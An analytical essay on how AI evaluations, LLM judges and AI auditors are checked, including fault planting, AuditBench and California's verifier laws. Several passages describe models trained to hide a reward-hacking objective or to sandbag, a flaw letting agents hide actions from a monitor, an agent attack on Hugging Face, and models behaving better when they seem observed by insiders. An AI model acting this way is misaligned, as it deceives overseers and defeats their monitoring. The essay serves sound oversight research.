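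| 4–8 | At best 1 of 2 | At best 2 of 4 | Both |
| 9–10 | Could be right on more than half | At best 2 of 9 | Strict |

(If a key has no good answers or no bad ones, only the other half of the standard applies.)

No answer key lets both graders meet the standard, so at least one of them is unfit, but the marks don't show which. If three answers are good, the strict grader may have passed two of them and failed all seven bad ones. If nine are good, the lenient grader may have made no mistakes.

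Suppose a fit grader must judge more than a share t of the good answers correctly, and more than a share t of the bad ones. Apart from rounding, an alarm based on totals then sounds when two graders' pass rates differ by at least 1 − t. To see why, let g be the share of answers that are good. A fit grader passes more than tg of all the answers and less than g + (1 − t)(1 − g), and these limits are 1 − t apart whatever g is. With a standard of 50%, the alarm sounds when the pass rates differ by at least 50 points. If the graders had passed eight and four of the ten answers, it would not have sounded, because both could have met the standard if seven of the answers were good.

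The alarm is therefore worst at catching the most common fault of LLM judges, passing almost everything. Two judges that pass 95% and 97% of outputs won't set it off unless the standard is at least 98%.

Comparing marks answer by answer can reveal more than comparing totals. Suppose the two graders each pass five of the ten answers, but no answer is passed by both. Their totals are identical, yet they disagree on every answer, so exactly one of them is right each time. Their success rates on the good answers must then add up to 100%, so they can't both be above half.

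Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that agreement never proves that judges are right, and that the alarm doesn't go off if they all make the same mistake. Agreement also can't show that the test measures anything worthwhile. If people have an answer key but doubt it, he suggests treating the key as one more grader. An alarm would then mean that the key or the judges are wrong, without showing which.

### A worked example that doesn't work

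Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the method with 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-bench. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each labeled every pair as A better, B better, or a tie. He reports that no answer key lets both graders get more than half right on each of the three labels, which triggers the method's alarm.

His published counts contradict this. Here is a key with 7 As, 13 Bs and 5 ties, set against the choices the graders made:

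| GPT-4's choice | Panel's choice | Pairs | Right answers in this key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 3 A |
| A | B | 2 | 2 A |
| Tie | A | 1 | 1 A |
| B | B | 10 | 10 B |
| Tie | B | 6 | 1 A, 3 B, 2 ties |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | 3 ties |

With this key, GPT-4 is right on 5 of the 7 As, 10 of the 13 Bs and all 5 ties. The panel is right on 4 of the 7 As, all 13 Bs and 3 of the 5 ties. Both are right on more than half of the items with each label, so the alarm should not have gone off.

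The reasoning behind the alarm is still sound, and only the calculation is wrong. But in the corrected example, the alarm fails to detect that both graders fell short. Judged by the votes of other human experts, GPT-4 was right on only one of four As and the panel on only one of seven ties. The mistake also shows that a method that needs no answer key still needs someone to check its arithmetic, though anyone can do that by hand in a few minutes.

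### An agent that judges evaluation designs

Other researchers accept the extra level of evaluation and use a language model to judge the LLM judges. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) survey this practice in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* and note that research has found significant vulnerabilities in LLM judges. A model that evaluates those judges may well have the same vulnerabilities.

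*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* applies the idea to whole evaluations. Its system, EvalAgent, writes evaluations of AI agents, and a second agent judges them against those of rival systems. The judge reads the plans, the code and records of what the tested agent did, then picks a winner on up to five criteria. Relevance of the metrics counts for 30%, code quality for 25%, and the other three criteria for 15% each. The researchers chose these weights by rule of thumb.

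The main evidence for trusting the judging agent is its agreement with three human experts, who compared EvalAgent with one rival in 40 cases, on five criteria each. The agent picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of the 40 cases, and it matched them on 150 of the 200 verdicts on individual criteria. It matched them only half the time on the quality of the plans.

The result of 39 out of 40 is less impressive than it sounds because EvalAgent won almost every case. The experts preferred it in 79.5% of their verdicts, so a judge that always picked EvalAgent without reading anything would have matched about 159 of the 200, more than the judging agent did. The experts' labels are some evidence that EvalAgent is better than its rival, but poor evidence that the judging agent could recognise a bad evaluation if EvalAgent wrote one.

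The models are also similar, since Claude models both wrote and judged all the evaluations. When the researchers replaced the judge with another Claude model, the two gave the same verdict 86.6% of the time. Separate runs of the original judge agreed with each other 84.2% of the time, so the replacement added little independent evidence.

Running the evaluations gives better evidence. EvalAgent's code worked and produced meaningful results on the first attempt in 65% of cases, compared with 30% for the same rival. Someone still has to decide which results are meaningful, but some failures are obvious, such as a metric that is zero for every input.

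The researchers could test the judging agent more directly by taking a sound evaluation, damaging a copy so that its grader gives every answer the same mark, and seeing which version the agent prefers. They wouldn't need an expert to tell them which one is worse.

### Counting faults by planting some

Software engineers call this error seeding, and also use it to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose someone plants 20 faults in a large benchmark, for example by changing correct entries in the answer key. A checker who doesn't know where they are finds 15 of them, along with 30 faults that nobody planted. If she also found 75% of the unplanted faults, there are about 30/0.75 = 40 of those, and she has missed about 10.

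The estimate assumes that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find. Even if they are, the estimate is imprecise with only 20 planted faults. A 95% interval for a detection rate of 15 out of 20 runs from about 53% to 89%, so the total could be from 34 to 57.

Planted faults don't measure how often a checker raises false alarms. A checker who called every item faulty would find all 20 planted faults. To measure false alarms, somebody has to check whether the 30 other reported faults are real, or include items known to be sound and count how many the checker wrongly rejects.

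Planting faults is especially useful for testing LLM judges, because a random sample often contains too few bad outputs. A developer can instead take, for example, 200 working bug fixes and put the original bug back into each one. It is then easy to measure how many the judge catches, though a restored bug may be easier to spot than a model's own mistake.

### Proficiency tests for laboratories

Laboratories have checked each other's work in a similar way for decades. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories, which measure it and report their results. The organiser then calculates a score for each one:

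z = (reported value − assigned value) / σ,

where σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction means that the laboratory should find out what went wrong. If the assigned value is 50 and σ is 2, a laboratory that reports 57 scores 3.5.

The organiser can set the assigned value by planting, for example by adding a measured amount of lead to clean water. The organiser then knows roughly what the laboratories should find. When this isn't possible, the organiser may use the consensus of the participants, but as with any check by agreement, most of them may share an error. If the true value is 50 but most laboratories lose some lead while preparing the sample, the consensus might be 43, and a laboratory that correctly reports 50 would score 3.5 and fail.

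Staff may also take more care with a sample they recognise as a test, so some organisers disguise test samples as ordinary work. Someone checking human labellers could likewise mix planted faults into the labellers' normal work.

An AI version could send the same 200 outputs, 40 of them with planted faults, to several evaluation teams and compare which faults each team's grader misses. This would test the teams' grading, but not whether their tasks were worth setting.

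### Known truth by trying everything

In *On Meta-Evaluation* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues got a known answer by running every case in a limited set. They compared ten established evaluation methods, and an eleventh based on one team member's earlier work, on eight tasks ranging from rainfall prediction to processor speed.

In one task, three language models answered 20 multiple-choice mathematics questions in 3,072 variants, which differed in features such as language, order of choices and number of worked examples. Li and colleagues averaged each model's score over all the variants and called this the ground truth. They then gave each evaluation method only some of the variants and checked its 95% confidence interval against that average. A method's "accuracy" is the share of 50 repetitions in which the interval contained the average.

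Two methods that use random sampling, the eleventh method and one modelled on randomised trials, exceeded 95% accuracy with 30 variants. A common design that picks one low and one high value for each setting, making 64 variants, levelled off between 30% and 50%. Evaluators who try a few hand-picked settings may therefore be wrong to assume that these represent the rest.

However, the ground truth is only the plain average over the variants that the researchers chose. Suppose 90% of users ask a question plainly, and the model scores 80% on that wording, while the other 10% use an odd wording on which it scores 50%. The plain average is 65%, but the average weighted by use is 77%. In three of the other tasks, Li and colleagues tested a method that samples conditions as often as they would occur in the real world. It did badly, largely because it estimates the weighted average and they compared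 its estimates with the plain one.

The accuracy measure also has a weakness, because it reflects how often intervals contain the true average but not how narrow they are. A sound random sample of any size should give an interval that contains that average about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute a jump in accuracy at around 30 samples to a change in the formula for the interval, so 30 shouldn't become a rule of thumb for sample size.

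The study is a fair test of whether a small sample can stand in for a larger set of conditions. It doesn't test whether the answer key is correct or whether the 20 questions measure mathematical ability, since every method used the same questions and key.

### Auditing models with a planted behaviour

Researchers have also planted faults in models to test the people and tools that audit them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal that objective. Teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it by testing the model's behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

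Three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. This result alone is weak evidence that the data made the difference, because a single failure would fall on that team one time in four by chance. The way the other three teams found the objective is better evidence. In a separate exercise that year, Taylor and colleagues found that auditors who could only send prompts and read outputs couldn't identify models trained to deliberately underperform.

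Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 target models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a language model judged that any guess described the planted behaviour.

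| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access to the target model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Prompts and outputs | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | Prompts and outputs | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, another automatic auditor | Prompts and outputs | 30.9% |
| A way to push the target's internal activity towards honesty | Internal workings | 22.3% |

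More access didn't guarantee better audits, and some tools made the agent worse. Pushing a model towards honesty often led it to claim faults it didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. In other cases the agent misread the evidence it had. Petri's summaries of one model plainly described enthusiasm that grew as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook it for flattery. None of the tools gave the agent the training data, so these results don't conflict with those of Marks and colleagues.

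The success rates are generous because an audit counts as a success even if nine of the agent's ten guesses are wrong. In a real audit, nobody would know which guess was right. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the agent would flag a normal model. The list of 14 behaviours is now public, so an auditor could name the same ten every time and succeed on 71% of the models (10/14), which is a higher rate than any tool in the study achieved. Future exercises will therefore need new behaviours.

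### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Detection rates for planted faults matter only if they indicate how well real faults would be detected, and *AuditBench* gives good reason to doubt that they do. The agent's average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest group had learned the behaviours from documents describing them, while the hardest had learned them from example conversations and had stronger training against admitting them. If the way a fault is planted can more than halve the detection rate, the rate for faults that nobody planted could also be very different.

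Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that real faults would be harder to find than planted ones. They point to research showing that the kind of narrow training used to plant faults changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. They recommend testing auditing tools on models made in many different ways. An evaluator can then report a range of estimates. If a checker finds 75% of one kind of planted fault and 40% of another, and has found 30 natural faults, the results suggest a total of between 40 and 75 natural faults. The range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, although the true total could still lie outside it.

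Eigler, Libovický and Hurych tested whether planted faults can replace human labels for ranking automatic metrics. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, they had language models damage the meaning of real texts by controlled amounts, used these texts to rank metrics for translation, question answering and summarisation, and compared the rankings with ones based on human labels. They report that the damaged texts were a reliable substitute, which is encouraging for languages other than English, where human labels are scarce. But the rankings only show which metrics are better than others, and a metric can come first in both while missing far more real faults than planted ones.

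Real faults can sometimes replace planted ones. Epoch AI has corrected a large share of FrontierMath's problems, so someone could give a checker the old version and count how many of the known errors she finds. This test would cover only errors that somebody has already found.

Two checkers can also test each other without planted faults. Suppose one finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second checker found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the faults, the estimated total is 24/0.6 = 40. This estimate works only if they search independently, and it is too low if both tend to overlook the same faults.

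Unrealistic planted faults can still be informative if it is clear whether they are easier or harder to find than natural ones. If they are easier, the checker who found 15 of 20 planted faults has found at most about 75% of the natural ones, so the 30 natural faults she found imply a total of at least about 40, apart from chance. Likewise, a judge that accepts half of a set of repairs with the original bug put back has failed, however subtle a model's own mistakes are. A judge that catches every one may still miss subtler mistakes.

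## Who checks the auditors

Suppose the developer whose model solved 80 of 100 programming tasks hires an outside firm to audit the result, and the firm finds nothing wrong. A customer who doubted the developer must now decide whether to believe a firm that the developer chose and paid. She can't repeat the audit because she doesn't have the model's transcripts or the grader, but she can ask what terms the firm worked under.

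### The parts of an outside audit

| Part | How an audit of the programming score fails if this part is weak |
|---|---|
| Appointment and payment | The developer picks a lenient firm, or the firm softens its report to win next year's contract. |
| Access | The firm sees the final run but not the four worse runs before it. |
| Criteria | Nobody agreed beforehand what would count as a serious fault, so the firm can call any fault minor. |
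| Evidence | The firm writes down what the developer's staff told it and never reruns the grader. |
| Publication | The developer announces that it passed an independent audit and keeps the report to itself. |
| Right to dissent | An auditor who thinks the score is wrong can't say so without breaking her contract. |

An auditor's strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A firm that sees everything but can't publish may help the developer fix its grader, but the customer learns nothing. Freedom to publish doesn't help the customer either if the firm saw only what the developer selected.

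Evaluators acknowledge the problem with payment. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Companies can also pay auditors in kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one in the attack. METR's published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little reason to think the credits bought leniency. But OpenAI could have made the investigation much harder by refusing the credits,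 and a model from the same family may overlook the same things.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. Verifiers may charge those companies market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending verifiers, for example over misleading audit reports.

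SB 813 regulates verifiers much more closely than their audits. It doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and it gives verifiers no right of access to models or staff. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what its audits found. Legislators could therefore know how a verifier works without knowing whether it has caught any faults. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed one of the agency's standards is relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers some reason to get an audit and leaves the court free to decide that the audit was poor.

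The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. They may not audit a company if they have an interest in it likely to impair their judgement, and they may not seek a job there during the audit. (An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.) They may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must give their report to the company, but the summary doesn't mention a duty to publish it.

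Newsom also asked four experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom released the resulting recommendations on November 18, and they would fill most of the gaps in the two laws:

- Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
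- The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked expertise.
- The state would consider assigning evaluations to verifiers itself, so that developers no longer chose them.
- Verifiers would get sufficient access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports.
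- Legal protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.

None of this is binding until the Legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### What developers have promised

At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Even a superficial audit would satisfy that pledge.

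Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more specific promise on September 12 that outside evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

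OpenAI announced its first four "embedded assessors" on November 16. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

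Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to make a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

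This right to dissent is real but limited. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, readers will learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something but may not be able to tell whether it was serious.

The terms are still better than those of an earlier exercise. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system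 in pilot review* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

Critics of the November programme object mainly to its limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can talk substantively. That would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

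Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, insists that auditors need access to people, but warns that auditors who have a desk in the office and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calling the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Short placements would reduce this risk, and so would having colleagues who never worked at the company review the draft report. Keeping auditors away from the staff would also reduce it, but they would lose their best chance of hearing about problems that nobody wrote down.

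### From access to evidence

For years, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Before release, a model can also do harm inside the company developing it, and that risk depends partly on the company's monitoring, which nobody can test from outside.

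Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a necessary distinction in its title, since auditors can have access to a great deal and still establish very little. One claim Apollo will test is that models haven't tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. Suppose a model makes such an attempt in one of every 10,000 sessions. An auditor who reads 1,000 random sessions has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one attempt (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and she would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. Finding no attempts in 1,000 sessions would therefore be weak evidence for the claim, even if she drew the sample herself and would have recognised an attempt.

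Testing a model from inside the company can also affect the evidence. Transluce reported in August that leading models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who tests a model from an employee's account may see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an external evaluation has to protect the evaluator's privacy as well as the model owner's. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them. Using devices issued by OpenAI, as METR and Redwood did, is a sensible precaution against leaks of OpenAI's code, but it does little to keep a test secret from OpenAI. The paper explores cryptographic and hardware methods that might protect both sides.

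In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Agreeing on the claims beforehand makes it harder for either side to change the question later. But a developer could state only claims it expects to be verified, so the evaluator should be able to add its own, such as "the monitor ran without interruption".

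### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

Evaluators have begun to draft rules for their own profession. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, proposed four levels of assurance in January 2026. The lowest is a short audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Customers could tell from the level how much an audit could have found, which they can't tell from the phrase "independently audited". The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness.

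In September more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested giving several evaluation groups the same access as a company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

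These rules would strengthen evaluators in negotiations, because a company can't easily play one evaluator off against another if all of them insist on the same terms. But the people writing the rules also work under them. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Evaluators have good reason to demand access and editorial control, but less reason to demand regular tests of their own competence. Customers and regulators are more likely to insist on such tests.

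### How laboratories and accountants are checked

A laboratory that tests drinking water faces the same question about its competence. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, it has to show that its staff are competent, its methods are valid, its instruments are calibrated and its commercial interests don't affect its results. An accreditation body sends assessors to watch the staff at work and examine the laboratory's records, including its results in proficiency tests.

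Another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, covers the accreditation bodies and, among other things, forbids them to sell the kinds of service they accredit. Assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies inspect each body to see whether it meets the standard. Bodies that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A laboratory in Kenya can then test a shipment for a buyer in Germany without a German laboratory repeating the work.

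No body in this system has authority over all the others. The Kenyan body might help assess the German one, the German one the Brazilian one, and the Brazilian one the Kenyan one. This resembles the circle in the regress argument, except that the participants also have evidence besides each other's opinions. Laboratories take proficiency tests that use known samples, and incompetent ones will do badly, whoever accredited them. Each body also has a reason to be strict, because it has to accept the others' results. It has some reason to be lenient too, because the others will assess it in turn, so the known samples matter a great deal.

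AI has part of this system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has procedures for handling AI risks, not that its model can repair 80% of programs. Accreditation of a laboratory to run AI evaluations would be more relevant to that claim, but it would mean little until someone had shown that the laboratory's methods were valid. Few AI benchmarks come with evidence comparable to a water laboratory's proof that its method detects lead.

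A public regulator oversees financial auditors. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts through its accounting. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from providing it with other services. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor.

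Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which re-examines finished audits. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. In about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, they found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They choose many audits because the risk of error seems high, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. No comparable figure exists for AI evaluators because nobody routinely re-examines their work.

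The board answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and people who lose money through a bad audit can sometimes sue. Courts and commissions also make mistakes, but they can still end a dispute because the law gives them the authority to decide it.

### Would paid verifiers go easy on developers?

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that AI evaluators are still too few and too new to provide the infrastructure of trust that AI needs. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, proposes that governments set safety standards and license verifiers to apply them. Developers who opted in would get some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier whose clients failed the standards could lose its licence. Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised California, described a similar scheme in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Supporters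 hope verifiers will compete to find better ways to measure safety.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects AI auditors to compete on speed and cost. He mainly compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If the agency was reluctant to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Government recognition of the agencies didn't prevent this. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, but a strict agency would have lost business at once.

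California's ban on payment by results wouldn't stop a developer from hiring several verifiers and publishing only the best result. If each verifier independently has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, a developer that hires three has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8³), and one that hires five has a 67% chance. The published result would be misleading even if every verifier were honest and charged a flat fee. The simplest remedy is to make developers disclose every verifier they hired, including those they dropped.

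Scholl's comparison is persuasive about developers who choose their own verifiers, but it doesn't show that every paid check fails. Manufacturers have paid laboratories to test electrical goods for over a century, and this works reasonably well because shops and insurers don't want the goods to catch fire. Scholl similarly says that buyers of buildings want strict fire codes. But he fears that some AI buyers will prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If he is right, someone who represents those people needs a say in choosing the verifier.

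Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, which Anthropic has endorsed. Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this idea. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

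The experiment tested all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the central fund. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are harder to arrange for AI. An engineer can check a reading of a chimney's smoke by measuring it again, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is safe without either having made a mistake.

Scholl objects that assigning verifiers at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The state could keep some competition by giving more work to verifiers that find more planted faults and raise fewer false alarms. A reputation for leniency would then bring them no business.

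Rotation replaces the auditor after a fixed period. An auditor who will leave anyway has less to gain from pleasing the developer, and her successor may notice what she missed. But each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and few teams have the expertise. American accounting law requires the people to change but lets the firm stay, which loses less knowledge but still gives the firm a reason to please its client.

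Liability can also make leniency unprofitable if the penalty is large enough. If a verifier expects to keep a $2 million contract by ignoring a fault, and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $40 million to outweigh the gain. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000 for their audits. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of that fine is about $37,000. Very large penalties might bankrupt a small nonprofit evaluator or deter it from doing the work. If reopening some audits at random raised the chance of detection to 50%, the necessary penalty would fall to $4 million.

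A government evaluator wouldn't need a developer's fees, but it might still need the developer's cooperation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with METR and Apollo, among evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. A government evaluator can also come under pressure from politicians who want a national company to succeed. Its main advantage is that a legislature can give it the power to demand access, while a contractor has to negotiate for access.

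Compulsory audits have a drawback too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. This is a reason to leave room for voluntary work that goes further, but a weaker reason to avoid compulsory audits, since a developer with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer for one.

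### Scriven's "smart enemy"

Scriven advises evaluators to have their work checked by a "smart enemy", or at least a tough rival, rather than a friend. Such a reviewer will be keener to find faults, less likely to go easy for a modest fee, and likely to start from different assumptions. The client could also choose the reviewer, and Scriven suggests the runner-up for the original contract.

In AI, the obvious choice for an expert, hostile reviewer is another developer. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. A rival has the expertise and motivation to find flaws, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them, and no developer will let a competitor read its unreleased code. An evaluator that has publicly criticised the developer may be a better choice. That evaluator should have to show its evidence, so that its mistakes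 are as easy to challenge as a friendly reviewer's.

Scriven would let the evaluator see a draft of the review and respond to it, and both sides could then revise their reports. But he considers it an ethical requirement that the client receive the reviewer's final report intact. When a developer hires someone to audit its own evaluation, the developer is the client, so this rule guarantees the full report to nobody else. OpenAI received METR and Redwood's full report, while the public received only a summary.

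Developers do have legitimate secrets, and publishing an unpatched vulnerability would help attackers. California's experts propose a reasonable compromise in which the regulator would receive the unredacted findings and could check that the published version didn't hide an unfavourable conclusion. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions gives readers some of the same protection, although they have to trust Apollo about what was redacted.

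## Deciding when to stop checking

A regulator that doubts an auditor's report can order a second audit, but someone could then ask who will check that one. Scriven agrees that meta-evaluators need evaluating too, but he denies that this leads to an infinite regress, partly because funding is finite and partly because the evaluator and the meta-evaluator judge each other.

He adds that the series converges quickly. If a programme costs $100,000, its evaluation might cost $10,000 and the meta-evaluation $1,000, and whoever evaluates the meta-evaluation gets a good dinner, partner included. If each level costs a tenth of the one before, the dinner comes to $100 and the whole endless series to

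10,000 + 1,000 + 100 + … = 10,000 / (1 − 0.1),

or about $11,100. Nobody can therefore object that endless checking would be unaffordable.

The cost of checking converges, but the remaining error may not. Klein observes that people stop giving reasons when they get tired. Finite funding similarly explains why checking ends, but it isn't a reason to trust the result. Mutual judgement is a better reply to the regress, because an evaluator who responds to the meta-evaluator's draft may expose mistakes in it. The two can still agree on the same mistake, as could accreditation bodies that assess each other without known samples.

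### How many faults remain

Suppose 10% of evaluations have a fault that reverses their conclusion, and each check finds 70% of the remaining faults. One check leaves 3% of evaluations with such a fault, and a second leaves 0.9%. This assumes the checks are independent, so that the second checker is as likely to find a fault the first missed as any other fault.

Now suppose that a fifth of the faults are invisible to every checker of the same kind. For example, people who only read the grader's logs can't discover that the answer key is wrong. The invisible faults still affect 2% of evaluations however many of these checks are run, while the visible faults fall from 8% to 2.4% after one check and 0.72% after two.

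| Checks made | Faulty evaluations left if checks are independent | Faulty evaluations left if a fifth of faults are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 2.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 2% |

Which column applies can't be determined from the first check's result. A checker who found 87.5% of the visible faults would find 70% of all faults and leave a fault rate of 3%, the same as in the independent case. A second check of the same kind would then leave 2.1% instead of 0.9%.

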